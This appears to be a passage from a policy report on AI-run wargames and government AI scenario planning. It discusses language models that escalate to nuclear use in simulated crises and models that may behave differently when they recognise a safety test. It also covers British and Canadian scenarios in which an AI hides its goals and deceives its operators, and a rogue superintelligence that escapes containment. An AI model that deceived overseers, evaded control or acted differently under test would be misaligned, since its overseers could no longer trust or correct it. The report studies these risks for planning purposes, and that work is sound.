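Hogan and Brennen, who designed Snow Globe, found that personas mattered a great deal. They simulated a border dispute 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run when both leaders were instructed to avoid war whatever the consequences, in 4 when one of them was instead instructed to put national aims first, even if that meant war, and in 14 when both were. These personas were goals for national leaders, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had described the temperaments of advisers on a committee, which may explain why the findings conflict. An agency would have to test in each new game whether the personas have any effect.

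One result suggests that models might predict the effect of a change in the scenario even if they get the overall level of aggression wrong. Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's intentions. Only China's intentions detectably affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. This is weak evidence, because a model could match the experts on two of the three conditions by ignoring them.

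### Simulated nuclear crises and a dispute over their cause

Also in 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run countries in simulated crises and scored how far the models escalated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which builds on their design, describes the models as off-the-shelf. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and that they readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons.

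In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both assess the situation, predict the other's move, announce an intention and then secretly choose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action does not have to match the announced intention. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaces an action with a more severe one.

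At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats and posturing by both sides, which are milder.) A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these cases an accident had made GPT-5.2's choice more severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six out of eight when there was one. Payne suspects that training to give harmless answers made it cautious until defeat was otherwise certain, but he cannot check this from outside OpenAI.

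The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Players could see the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence that escalation gained territory. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but the rules for resolving a turn included no penalty for civilian deaths. However, the rules can't fully explain the models' behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in one scenario without a deadline, 40 turns passed without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

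League and Dawson, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with their own AI players. The players represented two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and avoided it again when the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson think the cause may be the goals built into such games. Payne looks for the cause in the models, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to training text full of writing about coercion and deterrence.

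League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle the matter. Their game also lacked two features of Payne's, a set goal and a menu of actions. They propose several hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying each feature separately. Snow Globe's border dispute gives their view some support, since players always chose their actions freely and only the goals changed. But the more warlike personas explicitly included the view that starting a war was acceptable, so the models may simply have followed instructions.

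Payne's study had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported on it. No people played his game, and generals who had to win under the same scoring might also have used nuclear weapons. Payne says that AI simulation needs calibrating against human reasoning. He told Axios that no one is "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists. An adviser that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as a routine option would be a problem even if the framing of the question were the only cause.

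### Why more runs do not remove bias

League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise weight, but it is still too high. The total error has two parts:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

Here n is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second part. Suppose a ministry wants to know how often its officials would order a strike in a certain kind of crisis, and the true answer is 20 per cent. One model orders it 50 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. The typical error below is the square root of the expected squared error, and the human players are assumed to behave just as the officials would:

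| Source of the estimate | Sessions or runs | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 10 | 13 |
| Model that strikes 50% of the time | 20 | 32 |
| The same model | 1,000 | 30 |
| Model that strikes 25% of the time | 20 | 11 |
| The same model | 1,000 | 5 |

Ten human sessions are better than a thousand runs of the first model but much worse than a thousand runs of the second. The ministry cannot tell which model it has without comparing the results with another source. Ten human sessions would probably reveal a bias of 30 points but not one of 5. The ministry would therefore need many human sessions, which have errors of their own, before it could rely on the model's runs.

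Running models from several companies would reveal each model's quirks but not a bias they all share, and they may share one if Panda and Reddie are right about the training text. League and Dawson also suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play and with historical crises. The historical comparison can mislead, because a model may recall what happened instead of responding to the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the map.

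The bias matters less if planners only want ideas. A single run in which an ally closes its ports may reveal a weakness in their plan, and they can judge that possibility on its merits. They would then learn little from the number of runs in which the ports close. Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much trust in the raw frequencies from Snow Globe.

### Models as forecasters

This bias matters in a forecasting model only if it makes the forecasts wrong, because the model does not have to resemble an official. Lamparth and colleagues cite two papers from 2024, one on models that approached human-level forecasting and one in which AI assistants made human forecasters more accurate. Karger and Tetlock, whose work on human forecasters is described above, wrote the second paper with two others.

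Payne's tournament offers newer evidence from inside a game. The models had to predict their opponent's next action on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the scale is uneven, and an average error can be as large as the gap between major conventional operations (80) and nuclear posturing (175).

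The models' predictions were worst when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An intelligence agency would care most about this kind of break in a pattern. However, no person forecast the same moves, so the results don't show whether the models forecast better or worse than people. The models' opponents were also other models.

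A fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions on the same day, before the outcomes are known, and to be graded by Brier score. Old questions, such as those in RAND's forecasting archive, are a poor test because a new model may have learned the outcomes from its training text.

Asking one model a thousand times is also no substitute for asking a crowd, because the answers may be nearly identical, and averaging them would then add almost nothing. Averaging helped in the warship example because the three advisers disagreed. An agency would gain more from a few models and people who make different mistakes, if it could confirm from their records that they do.

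### Governments facing AI, played by an AI

A language model playing a war leader can draw on records of real wars, but there are no records of a government dealing with AGI, only novels, essays and published scenarios such as *AI 2027*. A model trained on these may repeat them, and an agency could then mistake an old guess for a new finding. Some of those guesses may have come from similar games, since *AI 2027* drew partly on tabletop exercises.

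Hogan and Brennen have already used Snow Globe to play a similar tabletop exercise, HAIWIRE, though it covers ordinary AI incidents at an organisation, not AGI. A small group may take twenty minutes or more to play it, but one simulated player answered for the whole group in less than a minute. They describe its response as well-rounded because it considered people and institutions as well as technology, but they do not compare it with the answers of a human group. Using a single player also leaves out disagreement between players, which was the source of much of what RAND learned from its crisis exercises.

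A model's choices about AI would also be hard to interpret. Suppose that models play the whole committee in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario and decide to keep the data centres running. They may have portrayed cautious officials correctly, or they may have reproduced the way their developer trained them to discuss AI, without any wish to protect themselves. That developer is a company that the government in the scenario might have to shut down. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) points to a further problem. A scenario about rogue AI looks like a safety test, and models may choose differently if they treat it as one.

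Models seem best suited to playing the AI itself, since human players cannot plan like a machine cleverer than they are. But a current model also differs from the machine in the scenario, and its developer has probably trained it not to act like a rogue agent. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed under a deadline, which also shows that a few sessions could give a misleading picture of a model. Organisers could have a model play the rogue agents in some runs and a person play them in others, with officials in all the other roles, and see whether the officials' advice changes.

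## How scenarios enter government plans

An exercise can change policy only if its results reach the officials who write plans. Scenarios are easier to share than games, because an official who took no part can still check her own policy against a written description of the future. The British government has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, worked through another set with CIGI.

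### Building a set of futures

Scenario builders first list the driving forces, the trends and decisions that will shape the outcome. Some look fairly predictable. The builders concentrate on the critical uncertainties, the forces that matter a great deal and could go either way. They define the extremes of each, combine the extremes into possible futures, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write a narrative for each of the few that remain.

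The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office followed these steps. In 2023 the office worked with more than 70 experts on a first set of scenarios. They settled on five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. With two extremes for each, there were 32 possible combinations.

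To shorten the list, the office used morphological analysis, which checks whether each pair of outcomes could occur together. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 such pairs. Each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out, say, very capable AI with very low use would remove eight combinations. The analysis left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which were not necessarily the five most likely.

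The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* became an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit.

For the second set, which appeared on 15 June 2026, the office worked with the technology department and the AI Security Institute. It separated the loss of jobs from the use of AI, which made six uncertainties, and broke these down into 28 narrower ones. It then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six:

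| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are judgements, and the office was not wholly consistent about them, since an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

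In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, companies give AI little autonomy, and the economy gains little. AI is equally limited in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which helps both businesses and criminals.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise it, unemployment stays stable and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, and most of the profits leave Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029, and the leading system hides goals of its own while controlling critical services.

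### What the British set leaves out

Five scenarios cannot cover every combination, and the gaps limit what a department can learn by testing a policy against them. Take-Off, the only scenario with a 5 for capability, has a 1 for security. If a policy fails in it, the department cannot easily tell whether the AI's ability or its hidden goals caused the failure. An earlier version of this scenario, AI on a Knife Edge, had a 4 for safety, but the office merged it with another about unpredictable AI. All three scenarios with capable AI also have high scores for use. The office concedes that legal, cultural or organisational barriers might lead people to make little use of capable AI, but none of its scenarios describes this.

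Even the lowest capability score in the set, 1, means AI substantially better than that of 2026. In the first set, the closest scenario to Slow Burn was AI Disappoints, which the office changed partly because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. A department that tested a policy against the old version would have to retest the policy.

All five scenarios assume that the British government takes no new action on AI, which lets departments compare policies against the same background. The worst outcomes therefore result partly from this assumed inaction, and a minister who reads the Transformation Economy scenario as a forecast of unemployment will overlook that.

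The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, but its key findings include some estimates of likelihood. For example, it finds that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which is the opposite of what happens in Open Frontier. A reader who accepts that finding has a reason to give Open Frontier less weight, although the office tells departments to use all five scenarios.

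### The Ottawa workshop

About 30 people attended the Canadian exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. They discussed scenarios that the organisers had chosen and set out in a background paper beforehand, whereas experts voted on the first British set.

The paper combined three uncertainties. AI progress could follow any of five paths, from a standstill to exponential growth that ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at most or all mental tasks. People either could or could not reliably control the most advanced systems. Those systems could belong to many organisations, to a few close rivals or to a single one. This gives 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, combinations, from which CIGI selected five:

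| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI, mostly controllable | Economic upheaval, and people slowly losing influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
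| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that obey their owners | War between the owners | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that obeys its owner | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | At least one superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

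CIGI favoured extreme futures because they are harder to handle and planners more often neglect them. It left out a future in which AI progress stops at AGI, arguing that the owner of such a system could run many copies at high speed and would soon have superintelligence. It considers human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, but included two futures with such control because some companies and policymakers hope for it. The participants discussed seven versions of the five scenarios, and five of the seven versions featured superintelligence.

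The choice of participants helps explain why the two sets of scenarios differ so much. Thirteen British departments and agencies contributed to workshops, including the Treasury and the education department, and job losses are a separate uncertainty in the British scenarios. The Canadian hosts wanted to study national security, and their scenarios are about control and rivalry. In the AI Stall discussion, participants raised job losses partly as a cause of unrest that criminals and extremists could exploit.

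National loyalties also influenced the discussion. Some participants called a superintelligence under Chinese control the worst thing that could happen, and no one in their discussion identified any benefits. Several considered American control less dangerous because the United States is Canada's ally. But participants who discussed American control named a nuclear confrontation as the main risk, since a rival might attack before the American lead grew too large. Canada would face that danger whichever power was ahead, because it comes from the size of the lead.

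CIGI's main recommendation is that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. It argues that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5 per cent. It also proposes limits on AI that could help attackers cause mass casualties, arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and safeguards against any one person or faction taking control of the most powerful systems. Its most far-reaching proposal is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable.

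Canada cannot carry out most of this list alone. CIGI suggests that countries in Canada's position lay the foundations of agreements that the leading powers could join later. The recommendations are the authors' own and do not commit the Canadian government. The British office recommends no policies and leaves departments to work out what its scenarios mean for them.

### Testing a policy against every scenario

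The Government Office for Science proposes using its scenarios mainly to stress-test policies. A department asks how a policy it is considering would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what would have to change for the policy to succeed.

Suppose that a navy has three options. It can delegate most of its planning to an AI system leased from an American company and cut officer training. It can buy AI assistants but continue to train officers to plan without them. Or it can hold to its present methods. The invented scores below show how well the navy would do in each British scenario, from 0 to 10:

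| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Assist | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Delegation works well if the AI is capable and does what its operators want, but it is disastrous in Take-Off, where the system has other aims and few officers can take over its work. Keeping current methods saves money in Slow Burn, but in Transformation Economy it leaves the navy far behind rivals that have adopted AI.

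A cautious admiral might choose the policy whose worst score is highest, which is Assist. If a colleague removes Take-Off from the table as too far-fetched, the worst scores become 5 for Delegate, 4 for Assist and 1 for Hold, and the admiral would choose Delegate by the same rule. Whoever chose the scenarios has in effect chosen the policy, perhaps without realising it.

Giving Take-Off a probability, p, is a less drastic step than removing it. If the other four scenarios share the remaining probability equally, the expected scores are:

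Delegate: 6.75 × (1 − p)

Assist: 5.75 × (1 − p) + 3p

Hold: 3.75 × (1 − p) + 4p

Delegation is best if p is below 25 per cent, assistance if it is between 25 and 67 per cent, and present methods if it is higher. The navy therefore only needs to know which range p falls in. If an expert panel were split between 5 and 15 per cent, delegation would still be best, but a split between 15 and 35 per cent would leave the navy unsure whether to choose delegation or assistance.

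The answer also depends on how the admiral scores the outcomes. A score of 0 for delegation in Take-Off makes losing control of the fleet only five points worse than a mediocre result in Slow Burn. If the admiral scored it at −100, delegation would stop being the best policy once the chance of Take-Off passed about 1 per cent. CIGI's argument about a 5 per cent chance has the same structure. It persuades people who consider the loss enormous, and those who dispute it may disagree more about the size of the loss than about the probability.

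Britain's health department assumed AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the important question is how the health system deploys it. The department therefore tested its policies against only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Staff revised the scenarios based on interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics, AI specialists and others.

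This kept the work manageable, but it left out the futures in which a hospital buys systems that never become reliable enough to work alone. Leaving the two slow scenarios out of the navy's table would increase Delegate's lead over Assist on a simple average from 0.2 points to 1.0, so the most ambitious use of AI would look safer. The policy with the best worst-case score would stay the same.

Another weakness of the table is that it treats the probability of each scenario as independent of what the navy does. The office asks planners to consider whether a proposal would itself make some scenarios more likely. One small navy makes little difference, but if every large navy delegated its planning to keep up with the others, they would help create the race that leads to Take-Off.

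### Measures that help in every future

Planners who cannot agree on how likely each scenario is can look for measures that would be worthwhile in all of them. CIGI calls these "no regrets" actions and contrasts them with "necessary bets", which a government would need mainly in one particular scenario. Its no-regrets list includes protecting computer systems from attack, reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and keeping physical copies of essential knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down.

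A participant compared such measures to wheelchair ramps, which also help people pushing prams or making deliveries. The comparison suits protection against cyberattack, because AI-assisted attacks occur or remain a threat in all five British scenarios, and better defences would help a hospital even if AI stopped improving.

It suits retraining less well, although CIGI puts support for displaced workers, including retraining and income support, on the same list. In the British Slow Burn scenario, an accountant who loses her job to AI could retrain for other office work. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, AI can do most of that work too, and the new jobs involve manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A data analysis course would then waste money, but income support would still help her. CIGI does not publish a score for each measure in each scenario, so readers cannot see how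 it dealt with cases like this.

Looking only for robust measures favours modest actions and excludes those that would be vital in one future and useless in the rest. An international power to stop the development of a superintelligence, for example, would have no purpose in the AI Stall scenario. CIGI notes that a government would normally prepare such measures and carry them out only if necessary. But it argues that sudden progress may leave no time for this, so governments may need to implement both the robust and the scenario-specific measures as soon as possible.

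Some of CIGI's proposals conflict, however. For the AI Stall scenario, it proposes removing regulatory obstacles to speed up AI adoption. For Precarious Precipice, it proposes international limits on the overall level of automation, if needed, to stop AI from replacing people in decision-making. A government could draft the second policy while carrying out the first, but it could not fully implement both, so someone would have to judge which future was closer.

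### Signposts that arrive in time

If the navy knew in advance whether Take-Off was coming, it could keep its present methods if it was and delegate if it wasn't. With a 20 per cent chance of Take-Off, its expected score would be 0.8 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 4, or 6.2, compared with 5.4 for the best single policy. A perfect signpost would therefore be worth 0.8 points, and an imperfect one would be worth less.

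The Government Office for Science asks departments to decide what they would measure to know which future was approaching. It does not give them a list of measures, but its narratives contain some candidates. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and freely downloadable models are about 18 months behind the best. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead and the gap between freely downloadable models and the best has narrowed. A finance ministry could track both market share and this gap with little effort.

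Other signs fit more than one scenario. Entry-level hiring collapses in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so a ministry that saw this happen would know that jobs were at risk but not whether the AI was still under control. The office reports that hiring has already slowed more for entry-level work and for jobs that AI could affect, but that there is little solid evidence that AI is the cause.

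The signposts may also come too late. Progress slows after 2028 in both of the slow scenarios, and the sudden changes in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029. Measurements of AI's ability in 2027 might therefore look much the same in all of these scenarios. A navy that had cut its officer training could not rebuild it in a year, so it would have to choose its policy before the signposts could distinguish between the scenarios.

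The most dangerous scenario might give no clear sign. In Take-Off, the AI deceives its operators, so incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. From outside, this could look like Augmented Growth, where the AI does behave well. CIGI's participants also feared concealment by people. Some thought a company close to superintelligence might start to weaken its competitors before announcing anything.

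Participants in Ottawa called for open international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measures and a planned response to each trigger. CIGI leaves scientists to define the thresholds. Planning the response is as important as the measurement, because officials who have not agreed on a response beforehand will have to argue about it when a threshold is crossed. European officials in the RAND exercises had this problem and lost time debating whether they were in a crisis.

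### Playbooks and the money behind them

A playbook sets out what to do when a trigger occurs. It needs to specify who can order an action, what evidence they need, and what happens if the action fails. CIGI sketches one for an emerging rogue superintelligence. Governments would first try to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs. If it had already escaped, they would shut down the internet and large parts of the world's digital infrastructure, and rely on isolated computers and non-digital backups in the meantime.

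The sketch does not specify who could give such an order, and a false alarm would be ruinous. Participants discussed destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses and expected this to cause mass starvation. A playbook for the worst scenario therefore needs strict rules of evidence, but a superintelligence might act before officials could satisfy them. CIGI regards such plans as a last resort and considers prevention far safer, because a rogue superintelligence might evade detection and then weaken people's resolve to act until it was too powerful to stop.

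Departments can start with less extreme cases. The British office suggests testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that unexpectedly fails, a trend that stops, and an event that nobody expected. In one of its examples, governments and AI companies agree on safety checks for new systems, but the checks fail because nobody can test a general system in all its possible uses. A department could write a playbook for that failure now, with rules for withdrawing a system that hospitals or courts already depend on. It could then rehearse that playbook, whereas the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game finished by listing playbooks that were missing.

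A playbook only works if the tools it mentions exist. CIGI's preparations for a rogue superintelligence include stockpiles, networks with no connection to the internet, and training for citizens. It calls the cost of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the risks and benefits but gives no figures, so a treasury official who accepted every scenario still wouldn't know whether to pay for the stockpiles or the networks first.

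A government could choose between tools by counting the scenarios in which each would help and dividing the benefit by the cost. Separate networks for power and water would protect against criminals, hostile states and rogue AI, while training citizens to resist a superintelligence would help in only one of CIGI's five futures. This favours the networks unless they cost far more, and engineers can estimate that cost without forecasting 2030.

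### How to grade claims of influence

Organisers of exercises often report that governments used their work. The evidence may be a participant's recollection, a citation in an official strategy, a line in a budget or a duty in law. These can't be ranked on a single scale, because they differ both in how firmly a government is committed and in how clearly the exercise caused the commitment. A participant may remember exactly which argument changed her mind, but nobody has to act on her memory. It is harder to trace a law to one exercise, even though the law binds everyone it covers, because dozens of people and events may have contributed to it.

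The table applies both tests to some of the cases described so far:

| Exercise | Reported result | Commitment | Link to the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| British wargame of 1905 | The army reworked its mobilisation plans | A military plan | Close: the game exposed the Admiralty's error about crossing the Channel |
| US Navy's Singularity game, 2017 | No recorded adoption of an idea | None | None recorded |
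| Millennium Project's study of AGI, 2023 | Former presidents of the UN General Assembly asked for an expert panel | An advisory panel | The organisers' own account |
| First British AI scenarios, 2023 | Wide use by departments | None stated | The producer's own account |
| Health department's adaptation of the British scenarios | A stress test of health policy | None stated | Direct, but the department names no policy that changed |

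The health department's work is the best evidence that the British scenarios reached policymakers. Officials outside the office that produced the scenarios spent time adapting them and consulting others about the result. The statement that the scenarios are "in regular demand" is weaker evidence, because a department can request a briefing and then ignore it.

Scenario work may also take years to produce results. CIGI chose its recommendations without asking whether they were politically acceptable in 2025, because it expects that a shock could suddenly make them so. It cites the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as earlier examples. On this view, a report that nobody acts on may still be useful if officials can find it when they need it. The participants also drew a less hopeful conclusion from the pandemic, that governments were not properly prepared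 for it even though people had expected such a threat.

Agreement between reports is not strong evidence of influence or accuracy, because the reports may share sources. The British and Canadian reports cite the same 2026 OECD paper on possible paths for AI and the same research on the length of tasks AI can complete. If a ministry later adopts an idea that appears in both, the idea may have come from either report or from a source they share.

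### A legal duty to study AGI

The United States has gone further than Britain or Canada in one respect, by legally requiring its defence department to study AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the compromise annual defence bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Congress enacted the provision on 18 December 2025 as section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026.

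The US secretary of defence had to establish a committee on the future of AI by 1 April 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The committee must meet every quarter, develop policies for adopting AI, assess how the technology may develop, analyse its risks and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* adds that the committee's analysis must cover how and when AGI might arrive, and competitors' progress towards it.

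These tasks resemble the early stages of building scenarios, because the committee has to identify the forces behind AI progress and consider how quickly they could lead to AGI. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the committee's purpose as forming the department's policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks. Since senior officials sit on the committee, its conclusions would reach decision-makers much more directly than those of an outside workshop. But if the committee began work on the deadline for setting it up and met once a quarter, it would have only three or four meetings before its report was due.

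A duty to study something is also weaker than a duty to act on it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that another part of the same act requires the department to write security standards for AI. Suppliers will have to meet those standards under all relevant procurement contracts. Section 1535, by contrast, obliges officials to consider AGI but leaves them free to conclude that nothing needs to change. An authorisation act also does not itself provide money, which Congress appropriates separately.

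The section shows that Congress wanted the Pentagon to think ahead about AGI, but not why. ARI, an advocacy group, counts it among five policy wins, so campaigners may have influenced it as much as any exercise did. The committee could make its own influences easier to trace by naming the scenarios and games it used in its report to Congress and stating which recommendations came from each. A later reader could then check whether the department had funded any of those scenarios or games.

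## What an exercise can and cannot show

Suppose the Pentagon's new steering committee writes in its report to Congress that players in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario wanted a quick way to trace AI-enabled attacks, and asks for money to build one. The request may be sensible, but the exercise supports it only if the scenario is credible, the players chose as real officials would, the facilitator did not steer them, other groups would have chosen the same way, and the after-action report is accurate.

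An argument that depends on all five of these claims can be weak even if each one is plausible. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 33 per cent. The conclusion could still be right if one of the claims is false. For example, a tracing tool might be worth buying even if the players imitated a cabinet very badly, but the case for buying it would then need other evidence.

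Edward Parson, a Harvard scholar of environmental policy, examined what people can infer from games in a 1996 book chapter, "What Can You Learn from a Game?". Smith and colleagues cite it to support their claim that games help when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem are related. But according to the blog post *Parson* (2007), which summarises and quotes the chapter, he considered games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essentials of a problem, and thought they had so far been most useful for prompting new ideas.

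### A credible scenario and a vivid one

Calling a scenario credible can mean that it could happen or that it probably will. RAND claims only that its scenario could happen. Its defenders can argue that this is enough reason for a government to prepare, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. But how much to prepare depends on how probable the scenario is, and an exercise can make players think it more probable without giving them any evidence.

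Psychologists have known since the 1970s that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine that Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything about the voters. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

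Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 1985). Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made the illness seem less likely. If this applies to AI exercises, players may come away more worried about robots that kill 26 people in Los Angeles and less worried about a gradual loss of human influence, whatever the real odds of each.

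Detail can mislead professionals too. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a 1982 study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Scenario writers have good reasons to add causes and details, but each addition makes the story less probable while making it more convincing.

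People in these experiments did short tasks and gave their estimates soon afterwards, so the results don't show how long such an effect would last in an official who had spent two hours in a fictional crisis. In the working paper *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, Parson (1996) warns that the vividness of games tends to make people too confident in the lessons. He also argues in their defence that decision-makers already draw overconfident lessons from vivid historical episodes and their own careers, which are equally small samples, and that organisers can at least replay a game under different conditions.

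Exercises may affect facilitators as well as players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running Intelligence Rising significantly increased their concern about an AI race, and especially about a direct military conflict. They may have learned something about how people behave in races, or they may have pictured such a war so often that it came to seem more likely. AI also advanced rapidly during the four years they ran the games, which may have increased their concern too. Organisers could separate these explanations by asking players before the session, just after it and six months later how likely they think such a war is, and asking the same question of people who had only read the briefing.

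### Students who outpredicted the experts

The players in an exercise will not lose their jobs or their cities if they choose badly, and some roles are hard to play even for people who know them well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of opposing parties. A sceptic could conclude that such players' decisions are weak evidence of what a real president would do.

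The best evidence against this conclusion comes from the New Zealand researcher Kesten Green. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts had decided. Some participants, mostly students, read a description of a conflict and used their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, received the same material by e-mail. Other participants, again mostly students, took the roles of the people involved and acted out the conflict, usually for up to an hour. Everyone had to choose from the same list of possible decisions. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision:

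| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Proposal for a commercial partnership | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American footballers' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
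| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Unaided judgement was no better on average than guessing. Game theorists did somewhat better, but only because of the conflict involving the drug company. The article *Role Play Works* notes that in the other five conflicts they were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for students who used unaided judgement. Role-players averaged 61 per cent in the same five conflicts.

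Who played made surprisingly little difference. In eight of the groups playing the steel company's managers, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of these groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups where he didn't assign roles this way. In the nurses' dispute, 16 of the 20 student groups chose the real settlement. Two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators ran out of time, but both chose the real settlement when Green asked how the talks would have ended. A defender of RAND could argue from these results that junior analysts are good enough stand-ins for a cabinet.

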